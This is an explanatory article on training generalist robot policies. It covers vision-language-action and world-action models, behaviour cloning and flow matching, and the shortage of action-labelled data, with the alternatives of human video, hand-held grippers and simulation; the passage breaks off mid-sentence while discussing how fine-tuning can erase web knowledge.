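# Pre-training and fine-tuning for generalist robots: what large unlabelled data teaches and what still needs action labels

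## Robot policies, action labels and the two-stage recipe

A generalist robot can do many different physical jobs on request, such as folding a shirt or clearing a table it has not encountered before. Since 2023 many roboticists have tried to build one by copying the method behind large language models, in which a big neural network is trained on a very large and varied body of data and then adjusted with a little data about the job in hand. But suitable training data is scarcer in robotics. A language model learns from text and produces text, whereas a robot has to produce movements, and almost none of the text, pictures and film on the internet comes with a record of movements that a motor could follow.

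### Policies, bodies and labels

The network that controls such a robot is a policy, a learned function that maps what the robot sees, plus an instruction, to its next movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $t$ is the current moment and $o_t$ is the observation, made up of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the state of the robot's own body $q_t$, usually its joint angles. Each $a$ is the action for one time step, and $A_t$ is a chunk of $H$ consecutive actions. The whole expression is the probability that the policy assigns to each possible chunk, given the observation. Most recent policies for handling objects output chunks because small errors accumulate faster when a policy chooses one action at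 a time. The *π0* policy from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses $H = 50$. Its robots take up to 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers at least a second of movement.

An embodiment is the particular body that acts, including its arms, hands, joints and cameras, and a human body counts as one. Bodies differ in how many numbers it takes to command them. One of the π0 robots, a single arm with a gripper, needs 7 numbers per step, while a pair of arms on a base that can roll in any direction needs 17. Black and colleagues trained one network on all their robots by padding every list of commands with zeros to 18 entries. Even with lists of equal length, the same movement still looks different in different bodies. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), which presents a model for humanoid robots, describes the resulting robot data as separate "data islands".

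One way around this is to describe only the end effector, the part of an arm that touches things, such as a gripper, a robot hand or, by analogy, a human hand. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses eight numbers for each arm, or sixteen for two arms: three for position in metres, four for orientation (a quaternion, which encodes a rotation), and one for how far the gripper is open, from 0 to 1. Because the format leaves out joint angles, it fits a human wrist as well as a robot's.

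An action label is the recorded movement or motor command for each moment of a demonstration. Ten seconds of two-armed work, recorded at 30 steps a second with sixteen numbers a step, gives 300 × 16 = 4,800 action numbers. A film of the same ten seconds holds 300 pictures and no action numbers. A viewer can see that somebody tilted a jug, but the file has no measurement of how many degrees the wrist turned, how wide the fingers opened or how far the action was from the camera. The sixteen numbers also don't include how hard the gripper squeezes.

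Action labels traditionally come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records its movements and camera images. The data then match what that robot can physically do. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) describes three drawbacks: each recording ties up a robot and an operator, the operator often cannot feel the object, and, as he understands it, only a fraction of the collected data turns out to be useful for training.

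### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to turn demonstrations into a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. For a policy that gives one definite answer, Liu, in *Imitation Learning*, states the goal as a least-squares problem. In the notation used above it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \lVert a - \pi_\theta(o) \rVert^2$$

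$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, split into $N$ pairs of an observation $o$ and the action $a$ that the expert took at that moment. $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the action the network outputs for $o$. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over the numbers that make up the action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of this sum over all the pairs.

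Squared error has a well-known weakness. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the answer with the smallest average error lies in between, and the gripper drives into the cup. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the goal is instead

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \right]$$

that is, choose the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over pairs from the demonstrations. Such a policy can rate both left and right as likely and the middle as unlikely.

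Both forms need an action $a$ in every term. Ordinary video supplies only observations $o$, so behaviour cloning cannot use it directly. To learn from video, researchers must either estimate the missing actions or first train on another objective. Even with perfect labels, behaviour cloning has limits. Liu notes that a cloned policy cannot reliably do better than its demonstrators and can fail when conditions differ from those in the demonstrations.

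### Pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning

A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. As Potter explains, a developer can take any passage, give the model part of it and have the model predict what comes next, so one passage yields many examples and nobody has to annotate them. The second stage, fine-tuning (many sources call it post-training), uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to bring out the behaviour the developer wants, such as answering questions.

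Black and colleagues adopted this division. They began with a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text, and pre-trained it further on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and several types of robot. Then they fine-tuned it on data for a single task, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest. They wanted both stages because a policy trained only on clean, expert demonstrations, which rarely contain mistakes, does not learn to recover from them, while broader, messier data contain recoveries but do not teach the robot to work quickly and fluently.

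Unlike the text used to pre-train language models, every hour of robot data in the π0 pre-training mixture carried action labels. The unlabelled web data was used earlier, to train the vision-language model. Roboticists who say they pre-train "at scale" could mean either stage.

Some recipes add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, filmed with cameras worn by people doing tasks, with software estimates of their hand motion. For mid-training, they recorded people and a robot doing the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of the same arrangement of cameras, collecting about 50 hours of human work and 4 hours of robot work. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task. Mid-training ties what the model learned from human hands to the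 cameras and joints of one particular robot.

The stage names mean different things in different papers. *Ego4WAM* (2026) uses "pre-training" only for learning to predict egocentric video without actions, and doesn't add action labels until mid-training. In EgoScale, the first stage already has estimated actions for every clip. Two papers that report "pre-training on human video" can therefore be testing quite different ideas.

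Co-training means training on several kinds of data in the same stage, and developers can do it at any stage. In *ActiveScale* (2026), for example, mid-training mixes human and robot demonstrations in a 1:1 ratio, so that the policy learns general manipulation skill from the human data while it continues to train on the robot's own actions. A final stage uses only teleoperated data from the target robot.

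Test conditions are in-distribution when they resemble the fine-tuning data and out-of-distribution when they differ. Ma and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned in a simulator on demonstrations with a plain background and fixed lighting. They then tested in the same setting and in scenes where the background, clutter and lighting were random and the table was up to 3 cm higher or lower. In a zero-shot test, the robot attempts a task for which it has had no demonstrations on its own body.

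### The data ladder

The kinds of data that go into these stages form a ladder, ordered by how much information about action each one holds.

| Kind of data | Action information it holds | What is still missing for the target robot |
|---|---|---|
| Web images and text | None; names, appearances and uses of things | Any movement at all |
| Ordinary video | Visible movement, with no numbers attached | Positions, rotations, grip |
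| Egocentric video with estimated hand motion | Approximate wrist and finger paths | Accuracy; a match between hand and gripper |
| Recordings from hand-held grippers | Path and opening of a real gripper | Joint angles; a check that the arm can follow the path |
| Demonstrations on other robots | Complete record for a different body | Translation to this body |
| Demonstrations on the target robot | Complete record that this robot can replay | Nothing but quantity and variety |

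The third rung depends on pseudo-action labels, which are movements that software estimates from video and that researchers use in place of recorded ones. To convert hand movements into gripper movements, Ma and colleagues measure the gap between the tips of the thumb and index finger and place it on a scale from 0 for a closed hand to 1 for an open one. Gaps narrower than the closed-hand reference count as 0, and gaps wider than the open-hand reference count as 1. If the two reference gaps are 2 cm and 10 cm, fingertips 6 cm apart score (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5, which is a half-open gripper. This method leaves out the other three fingers. Zheng and colleagues keep them by converting 21 tracked points on each hand into the 22 joint angles of a particular robot hand. However, they describe the underlying estimates as noisy and mix in a smaller dataset that a headset had tracked more precisely.

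Hand-held grippers avoid the estimation because they record their own path and opening while a person uses them to do the task, at home or in a shop. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* that these recordings include no arm, and therefore no joint angles, and that somebody still has to convert the path into one that a given robot can execute.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1 arranges training data in a pyramid, with less data in each higher layer and the data more specific to one robot body. Web data and human videos are at the bottom, synthetic data from simulators and video generators in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top. Ye and colleagues use five layers: real robots, hand-held grippers, film of people, simulation, and general web data. They put simulation below film of people, the reverse of NVIDIA's order. The orders differ because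 simulation's rank depends on the criterion. A physics simulator records every command and contact exactly, so it would rank near the top on action information alone. But its physics is only approximate, while film of people shows real physics.

To train on every layer of data at once, NVIDIA's engineers gave the unlabelled videos stand-in actions. These were either latent actions (codes inferred from the change between frames) or actions predicted by an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next. The engineers treated these videos as if they came from additional robots.

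### Vision-language-action models

One of the two dominant designs is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built by adding an output for robot actions to a vision-language model. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was the first VLA. It represented actions as text tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and produces.

In π0, an image encoder converts the two or three camera images into tokens of the same form as those for the words of the instruction. The vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, processes the images and instruction together. A second, much smaller set of parameters, the action expert, takes in the joint angles and a chunk of random numbers. Over ten rounds, it uses what the larger model has computed about the scene to turn the random numbers into a chunk of movements.

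The method behind those ten rounds is flow matching. During training the computer takes a recorded chunk $A_t$, draws a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size (for π0 that is 50 steps of 18 numbers, or 900 in all), and picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It blends the two,

$$A_t^{\tau} = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

and trains the network $v_\theta$ to point from the noise towards the recorded action:

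$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t) - (A_t - \epsilon) \rVert^2 \right]$$

The average runs over the demonstrations, the draws of noise and the values of $\tau$. Suppose that for one of the 900 numbers the recorded value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway along, at $\tau = 0.5$, the blend is 0.2, and the right output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Half a step of that size from 0.2 lands on 0.8. To generate an action, the robot's computer begins with pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and moves a tenth of the way along the predicted direction ten times. Different starting noise can end in different movements, so the policy can go left of the cup on one attempt and right on the next without ever averaging the two. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, $\epsilon - A_t$, but their own rule for generating actions requires $A_t - \epsilon$.)

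Flow matching is still a kind of behaviour cloning, because its loss contains the recorded actions $A_t$. Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in frontier VLAs, though other systems output discrete tokens or predict the action values directly. Designs also differ in how closely they join the vision-language model to the action module. In GR00T N1 the two are separate but trained together. The vision-language model runs ten times a second, while the action module produces movements at 120 steps a second.

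### World-action models

A world-action model, or WAM, is a policy that builds on a video-generation model and learns to predict both future images and actions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, separate it from a plain world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action but does not choose the action. In the notation used above, their WAM is

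$$p_\psi(F_t, A_t \mid o_t), \qquad F_t = [\hat{o}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{o}_{t+H}]$$

Given $o_t$, which contains the current images and the instruction, a model $p$ with parameters $\psi$ predicts the next $H$ observations $F_t$ (the hats mark them as predictions) and the chunk $A_t$ of $H$ actions that should produce them. A VLA predicts only the actions.

HumanWAM-Vanilla, a model from Ma and colleagues, combines Wan2.2, an existing video generator with 5 billion parameters, with an action expert that has the same number of layers. The model receives one camera image, the instruction and the state of the arms. The video part learns to produce the coming frames, and the action part learns to produce the actions for the same stretch of time, each made up of sixteen numbers. In one version, the action part has access only to the current frame, so the robot can skip generating video when it runs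 and act quickly. In another, it also has access to the predicted frames, so the model has to predict those frames first and then produce movements to match.

Different WAMs use action labels at different points. Zhang and colleagues describe four designs. In the simplest, imagine-then-execute, a video model that can train on unlabelled video predicts future frames, and a separate model trained on labelled robot data converts them into movements. Errors in the predicted frames carry over into the actions. Other systems save time by leaving the video unfinished and passing only the video model's internal features to the action part. Joint models generate frames and actions in a single network, which keeps the two consistent, but adapting the network requires labelled robot data. The fourth design uses video prediction only as an extra training task and drops it when the robot runs.

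A WAM that generates no video at run time is much like a VLA, and some VLAs now predict future images too. The more lasting difference is in what the core of the policy learned first. A VLA's core starts with still images paired with text, while a WAM's starts with how scenes change over time.

### The question and the competing views

Roboticists disagree about how much of a robot's competence can come from data without action labels for its own body, and how much must come from demonstrations on that body. Most working systems combine sources, so the disagreement is mainly about which source will contribute most. Advocates of vision-language models argue that web data already teach a model about objects and instructions, and that labelled demonstrations from many robots can then teach it to move. Others favour estimating hand motion from video of people. They argue that because people far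 outnumber robots, these estimates can serve as the large labelled collection that robotics lacks. Researchers who train on raw video argue that learning to predict what happens next teaches a model most of what matters about the physical world, so a small labelled set is enough to connect that knowledge to the motors. Sceptics argue that skilled handling depends on touch and force, which web pages and video don't record, so no amount of pre-training on them will make a robot dexterous.

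## How much action-labelled data exists, and whether more can be made

All of these camps start from a shortage of robot data with action labels, but how severe it looks depends on what is counted. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, collected the published durations of the main data sets. Most of the robot figures in the table below are theirs, as is the figure for HumanNet, a collection of human video that some of them helped build. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), on a policy for the ZERITH H1 robot, gives the size of ABC-130K, a newer public set. The training mix for GR00T 2, NVIDIA's November 2026 successor to GR00T N1, comes from 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, describes Human-1M, which NVIDIA released the same month. The figures for *Egocentric-100K* and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*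 are the developers' own.

| Collection | Kind | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | Public robot data | 350 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Public robot data, pooled from 60 sets | 2,000–3,000 |
| AgiBot World | Public robot data | 2,976 |
| ABC-130K | Public robot data | 3,591 |
| All public robot data | Estimate | about 20,000 |
| π0 training data | Company robot data | over 10,000 |
| GR00T 2, robot part | Company training mix | 23,500 |
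| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage | Company data from hand-held grippers | over 100,000 |
| Egocentric-100K | Public video of factory workers | 100,405 |
| Human-1M | Tracked video of people | 100,000 public, of 1,000,000 |
| HumanNet | Video of people from the web | 1,000,000, over 800,000 of them egocentric |

The public total is a generous estimate. The separate real-robot releases that Ma, Bi and colleagues list, plus ABC-130K, add up to only about 11,000 to 12,000 hours, and some of the releases may overlap. Their list also has a pool of about 35,000 hours, but it includes simulated robots. Even 20,000 hours is little more than two years of continuous recording, and a single company now trains on more.

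The human collections are far larger, but their hours are not equivalent to robot hours, or to each other. HumanNet is web video, so software has to estimate the hand positions afterwards. Human-1M comes with head and hand tracking. Lightwheel's *EgoSuite-Open100K* also pairs egocentric video with 3D hand positions, and is planned to reach 90,000 hours. Labellerr, a data-labelling company, reports in *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* that Build AI, the maker of Egocentric-100K, also released roughly a million hours in April 2026. Size is therefore a poor guide to which set is most useful, and the size ranking changes every few months.

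### Why an hour of teleoperation costs so much and holds so little

Each hour of teleoperation needs a robot, a trained operator, a control rig and a scene that somebody has set up beforehand. Ma, Bi and colleagues put the cost of even ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed rig, at about 20,000 dollars per station. The labour and hardware costs recur, so twice the data costs roughly twice as much. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work gives just eight more hours of data.

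In practice the yield looks lower than that. AgiBot World was collected with about 100 robots, so its 2,976 hours are about 30 hours per robot, less than a working week. DROID has 350 hours, collected by 50 people over 12 months, or 7 hours per person. Not all of the collectors will have worked on it full time, but setting up scenes, resetting objects and discarding bad recordings presumably took much of the year.

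The 14,228 workers in Egocentric-100K contributed an average of 7.06 hours each, about the same as DROID's contributors. The collection is 287 times the size of DROID because 285 times as many people took part. So many people could take part because a head-worn camera needs no robot, operator training or staged scene. Companies have begun to recruit for this directly. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that the start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work and counts three frontier AI labs among its customers. Much of the remaining expense is in curation: filtering, removing duplicates, checking privacy and estimating hand positions. Most of that is computing, which gets cheaper per hour of video, unlike an operator's wages.

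An hour of teleoperation also contains less activity than an hour of egocentric human video. In HumanScale, 100 hours of robot data held about 8,000 trajectories (recorded runs through a task or part of one), while 100 hours of egocentric video held about 45,000. That is an average of about 45 seconds per robot trajectory and 8 seconds per human one. Ma, Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to slow robot arms and long pauses. In samples of about two hours from each pool, the human movements were smoother and had much less idle time.

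The trajectory counts are weaker evidence than they look, because whoever prepares the data decides where one trajectory stops and the next begins. AgiBot World divides its 2,976 hours into about a million trajectories, or roughly 34,000 per 100 hours, which isn't far below the human figure, while ABC-130K's episodes average 99 seconds. The ratio of 45,000 to 8,000 therefore reflects both a real difference in pace and a difference in how people divide the recordings. The idle-time measurement doesn't depend on those divisions, but Ma, Bi and colleagues filtered their human video first, which would have removed some of the dull stretches. A person's hands are clearly faster than a remote-controlled arm, but it is much less certain that they are five or six times as informative per hour.

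### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, gives the best-known measure of the shortage. It compares the data used to train large vision-language models with that used to train robot policies by converting both into time.

He begins with the web data. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that go into such a model. He takes the conversion from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and gives only the result, but a rough version for text alone is easy to build. Potter puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. Suppose it is 20 trillion, a token is three-quarters of a word, and someone reads 250 words a minute without ever sleeping. That person gets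 through about 333 tokens a minute, and the total time is

$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{333\ \text{tokens/min} \times 525{,}600\ \text{min/year}} \approx 114{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Robot recordings already have a length, so they need no conversion. In 2025 Goldberg put the largest reported robot dataset at about one year, or 8,760 hours, which is consistent with the 10,000 hours behind π0. Dividing the earlier figure by this one gives a ratio of about 100,000, the gap he states in the abstract for an MIT seminar.

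A large team of people and robots collected that one year of data in slightly under a year. At that pace, collecting a robot data set the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

The arithmetic behind the ratio is reasonable, but the waiting time depends on a collection rate that nobody, including Goldberg, expects to stay fixed. A stock of data that starts at one year and doubles annually passes 100,000 years after 17 doublings. The stock has already grown a good deal since he wrote. The robot part of GR00T 2's data is 2.7 years long, Xiaomi's gripper recordings total more than 11 years, and all of Human-1M totals 114 years. The gap between Human-1M and 100,000 years is a little under 900-fold. Goldberg would object that Human-1M isn't robot data, since he counts only video combined with robot motion commands. He excludes internet video, including the about 35,000 years he says YouTube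 alone has, because nobody can yet recover precise 3D finger movements from 2D pictures. That objection applies less to recordings made with sensors that track the hands or the gripper during the work.

The amount of data a robot needs is also open to dispute. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. At the same reading speed, those would take about 1,700 years to read, which would shrink the gap by a factor of nearly 60. A robot might need less data than a chatbot, or more. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that he expects it to need more because he thinks training robots is much more complex, but neither view is based on measurements.

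Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing robot data with text. An hour of reading at the speed above covers 20,000 tokens. An hour of two-armed work, recorded at 30 steps a second with sixteen numbers a step, holds 1.7 million action numbers and 108,000 images from each camera. Most of those action numbers are almost identical to the ones before them, so the robot hour doesn't hold 86 times as much information as the reading hour, but the two aren't obviously equal.

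The most important assumption in this comparison is that robot data must match web data in quantity. Policies such as π0 are built on vision-language models, so they already benefit from the web's 100,000 years of data. Their robot data only has to supply what text and pictures leave out. If that missing part is small, the gap matters little, but if it is most of what skilled handling requires, Goldberg's ratio may even understate the shortage.

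Data from Goldberg's own company is another reason to be careful with the number. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes package-sorting machines that have recorded 22 years of data over four years while handling more than 100 million parcels. That is 22 times as many hours as the "largest" set in his calculation. His proposed remedy is to have more robots collect data while doing paid work. He presumably leaves Ambi's data out of the comparison because it covers one kind of job, which suggests that variety matters to him at least as much as hours.

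### Recording a gripper without a robot

The strongest reply to Goldberg is that people can produce action labels without a robot, by working with hand-held grippers. Such a gripper records its path and opening, which are the same quantities that a policy outputs when it controls an end effector. *WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on models that predict long robot tasks, describes converting these recordings into the same format as its robot data, but only when the gripper and its cameras are fully calibrated, meaning that their geometry and relative positions are known precisely. Without calibration, an error of a few millimetres in the camera's position would end up in every label.

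Xiaomi's engineers have taken this furthest among the published recipes. They collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers and egocentric cameras, in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. That is about five times the estimated public supply of robot data. The recordings came with movement labels but also needed text descriptions, and having people describe 100,000 hours would have been prohibitively slow. Instead, the engineers cut each recording into pieces of equal length and had a vision-language model describe how the gripper and the objects changed during each piece. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks. In pre-training, the policy learns to produce the movements that lead from the current scene to a described one.

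In a second stage, the policy was trained on more than 10,000 hours of data from various robots. It learned to control real arms instead of hand-held grippers, and to follow ordinary commands instead of descriptions of the result.

The policy's error on held-out actions fell as the engineers used more gripper data and larger models. Versions with stronger pre-training also did better on real robots in unfamiliar places. The engineers then fine-tuned the policy on four difficult dexterous tasks, with less than 10 hours of data per task on average. It succeeded 75% of the time, against 40% for π0.5, a successor to π0.

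These results are good evidence that gripper recordings can teach a robot to move, since the improvement carried over to real machines. They are weaker evidence that such recordings can replace robot data, because the second stage alone used as many robot hours as π0's entire collection. The comparison with π0.5 also can't isolate the contribution of the gripper recordings, because it compares two companies' entire training recipes, which use different models and data.

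GR00T 2 offers a narrower test. According to 易, its pre-training included 10,000 hours of hand-held gripper demonstrations. In one experiment, a robot arm learned the task of assembling a toy truck only from gripper demonstrations and succeeded 60% of the time. Adapting the model to the arm's hardware still required some general movement data.

The handheld gripper is used without the rest of the robot, so a person can reach round a shelf or twist a wrist in ways that a particular arm cannot follow. Collecting data this way saves the cost of a robot, but someone must still be paid to do every task with the device in hand. The amount of data therefore depends on how many people are collecting it.

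### Labels from simulation

A physics simulator produces action labels automatically, and it can run thousands of robots at once, day and night. Goldberg accepts that this works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but he disputes that it works for handling objects, where the outcome depends on small deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Those are hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. NVIDIA sells simulation tools, but its page for DreamGen, a system that makes synthetic robot data with a video generator, lists heavy manual engineering and the gap between simulation and reality as drawbacks of simulators. DreamGen doesn't use a physics engine, but the actions paired with its generated videos are again estimates.

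Simulators have improved since Goldberg's editorial. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA announcement, describes researchers using them for gear alignment, cable connection and small assembly, and for soft objects such as cables and cloth. The company MicroAGI trained GR00T 2 further in simulation to swap Ethernet cables with a real arm. Goldberg had this kind of contact-heavy job in mind, so it is now too strong to say that simulation doesn't work for handling. However, the training environment had to match the job, and MicroAGI automated the creation and calibration of its simulations to achieve this. Doing the same for every object in a kitchen would be much more work.

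Simulation can also convert film of people into robot data, and this may be the most promising way to manufacture labels. NVIDIA's Video to Data workflow, which Docca also describes, turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. One way to do this is with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. Software first estimates how the person's hands and the object moved. An engineer then puts a model of the object and of the target robot into a simulator, and the robot practises until the object moves as it did in the video. A simple score for each moment is

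$$r_t = \exp\left(-k\,\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the simulated object, $\hat{x}_t$ is its position in the video and $k$ sets how strict the score is. With distances in metres and $k = 1{,}000$, an object 1 cm off its path scores 0.90, and one 5 cm off scores 0.08.

Video does not record forces, so a robot that only places its fingers where a person's fingers were may touch a jug without gripping it. Training in a simulator corrects this, because an attempt scores badly if the jug fails to rise, and training continues until the robot squeezes hard enough. The finished run contains exact commands for every joint of the target robot, although no one steered it.

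The commands are exact only for the simulated world. If the simulator has the jug's weight or friction wrong, the robot learns the wrong grip, and if the software misjudged the path in the video, the robot reproduces the mistake. According to 易, the GR00T 2 training mix consists of human video, hand-held grippers and teleoperation, with no simulated hours, even though NVIDIA makes the simulators.

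### Which kind of scarcity

Recordings of hand movement are no longer scarce for well-funded companies. Xiaomi and NVIDIA each have more than 100,000 hours. University labs have access to less, because NVIDIA has released only 100,000 of its million hours, according to O'Shei. That is still about five times the amount of publicly available robot data.

Variety is a harder problem, and more hours don't automatically solve it. DROID has about an eighth of AgiBot World's hours but covers 564 scenes, compared with 106. Ambi's 22 years of data cover parcels. Ma, Bi and colleagues found a wider range of actions, objects and places in their human video than in the same number of hours of robot data. This is partly because the human clips are shorter, so two hours contain more of them. But they also found that adding robot hours from similar laboratory settings barely improved predictions on unfamiliar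 tasks, as one would expect if those hours mostly repeated the earlier ones.

Developers' choices of training data suggest that data from the target robot is still scarce as well. Robot recordings make up only about 5% of GR00T 2's 436,500 training hours and 9% of Xiaomi's, but both companies still use them. The ZERITH team selected 6,000 hours from its own robot for pre-training, although it also had several large public sets. *WALL-SS* used a million public trajectories and still added private demonstrations, recorded with the cameras placed as they would be on the working robot. Such data can't be pooled in advance for a new robot design, because none exists yet.

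The most valuable robot data may come from the hours in which something goes wrong. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which argues against relying on ever larger end-to-end policies, notes that successful demonstrations tend to lack near collisions, unstable grasps and the odd positions that follow an earlier mistake. A person using a hand-held gripper rarely gets into the situations that a robot's own mistakes create. Simulation can produce any number of failures, but only under simulated physics. *WALL-SS* keeps recordings of robot failures, recoveries and human interventions as a separate part of its training data. Collecting these recordings requires running a policy on a real robot and letting it make mistakes.

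## The case for vision-language models fine-tuned on robot demonstrations

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, is the best-known advocate of building robot policies on vision-language models. Its engineers use web images and text to teach a model what a mug is, which mug someone means by "the chipped one" and where mugs usually go. They use demonstrations to teach it to move, and they hold that these have to come from real robots.

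### The argument against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, defended that last condition in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. A spork combines a fork and a spoon but does neither job well. Levine uses the term for surrogate data meant to spare developers the cost of collecting robot data at scale, namely simulation, video of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers.

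He argues that surrogate data help only with behaviours that the real robot can perform, that the surrogate can show, and for which the model cannot distinguish surrogate recordings from real ones. A network that can distinguish a human hand from a gripper can learn separate movements for each, and then the film of hands has no effect on what the robot does. Developers can try to hide the difference, for example by painting the person's arm out of the picture or asking people to work with two fingers. Each of these fixes rules out some behaviours, and a larger model is better at detecting any difference that remains. Hiding more information from the model would let more behaviours meet all three conditions, but the policy may need that information to handle unfamiliar scenes.

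Levine accepts surrogate data as a supplement to a base of real robot experience. Some readers thought this left out the harder question of how much real experience a learner needs. One commented that a tennis player can build most of their skill in drills and play strong opponents afterwards. Xiaomi's results also count against a strong version of Levine's argument, that surrogate data becomes less useful as models improve, because its policy kept gaining from gripper recordings as the model grew. Xiaomi then trained the policy on robot data in a second stage, which fits Levine's milder claim that surrogates work as a supplement.

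### Actions written as text

Google DeepMind's engineers showed in 2023, with RT-2, that web knowledge could improve a robot's behaviour. They wrote robot actions as text so that two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, could produce them without any new parts. Each action had eight components: one that ended the task, three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The engineers divided the range of each continuous component into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number as a word.

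Suppose the hand can move up to 5 cm either way along one axis in a single step. Dividing this 10 cm range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.4 mm wide, so a movement of +2 cm falls in bin (2 + 5) / 10 × 256 ≈ 179. The model outputs "179" as it would any other word. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. For PaLM-E, the engineers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent the bins.

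Once actions are text, the training objective for text also works for robots:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, I, \ell)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the correct answer, $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, $I$ is the image and $\ell$ is the question or instruction. The answer can be a sentence about a photograph or a string of eight numbers for a robot arm, so both kinds of example fit in the same batch. Training on web examples alongside robot data produced a policy that generalized better than one fine-tuned on robot data alone.

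The demonstrations came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. RT-1, an earlier Google policy, learned from the same demonstrations but was not built on a vision-language model. In about 6,000 trials, RT-1 and RT-2 did similarly well on tasks from the robot data. With objects, backgrounds and rooms absent from that data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. RT-2 also responded to words that no demonstrator had used, for example by reaching for a toy dinosaur when told to pick up the extinct animal.

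RT-2's developers acknowledged that web training widened the range of things the robot could act on but gave it no new motions. It could pick up the dinosaur because it had already learned to pick up many other small objects. The largest version of the model, with 55 billion parameters, chose only one to three actions a second.

### A separate network for movement

The delay comes partly from the model's size and partly from the way a language model produces tokens one after another. A full π0 chunk would take 900 tokens in RT-2's format, one for each number. Physical Intelligence's engineers have used two ways around this. One is FAST, a compression method that describes each joint's path over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, discards the tiny fast ones and packs the rest into a much shorter string of tokens.

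π0's action expert works on all 900 numbers in a chunk at once, and its precision doesn't depend on bin width. The vision-language model runs only once per chunk, while the ten rounds of flow matching use a network about a tenth the size of that model.

π0.5, from 2025, uses both. In its first training stage everything is tokens, including robot actions that FAST has compressed, questions about web images, and short descriptions of the next step in a longer job. The engineers then added an action expert and trained it with flow matching. When the robot runs, the model first outputs a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert produces the movements for it. The engineers tested π0.5 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training data. When they left the web data out of training, the policy became much worse at following commands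 about unfamiliar kinds of object. This is what one would expect if web data mainly supply meaning.

Training on robot demonstrations has also achieved more than some specialists expected. The designer of a set of household challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had assumed inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to do both using only cameras, but they needed many demonstrations. He says somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings.

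### Why robot training can erase web knowledge

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot data can damage the knowledge that made it useful. The newly attached action network starts with random weights, and its early errors alter the pre-trained model.

A model with two weights is enough to see this. Let the backbone turn an input $x$ into a feature $h = ux$, and let the action network turn the feature into a movement $wh$. If the recorded movement is $a$, the squared error is $(a - wux)^2$, and training changes $u$ in the direction opposite to

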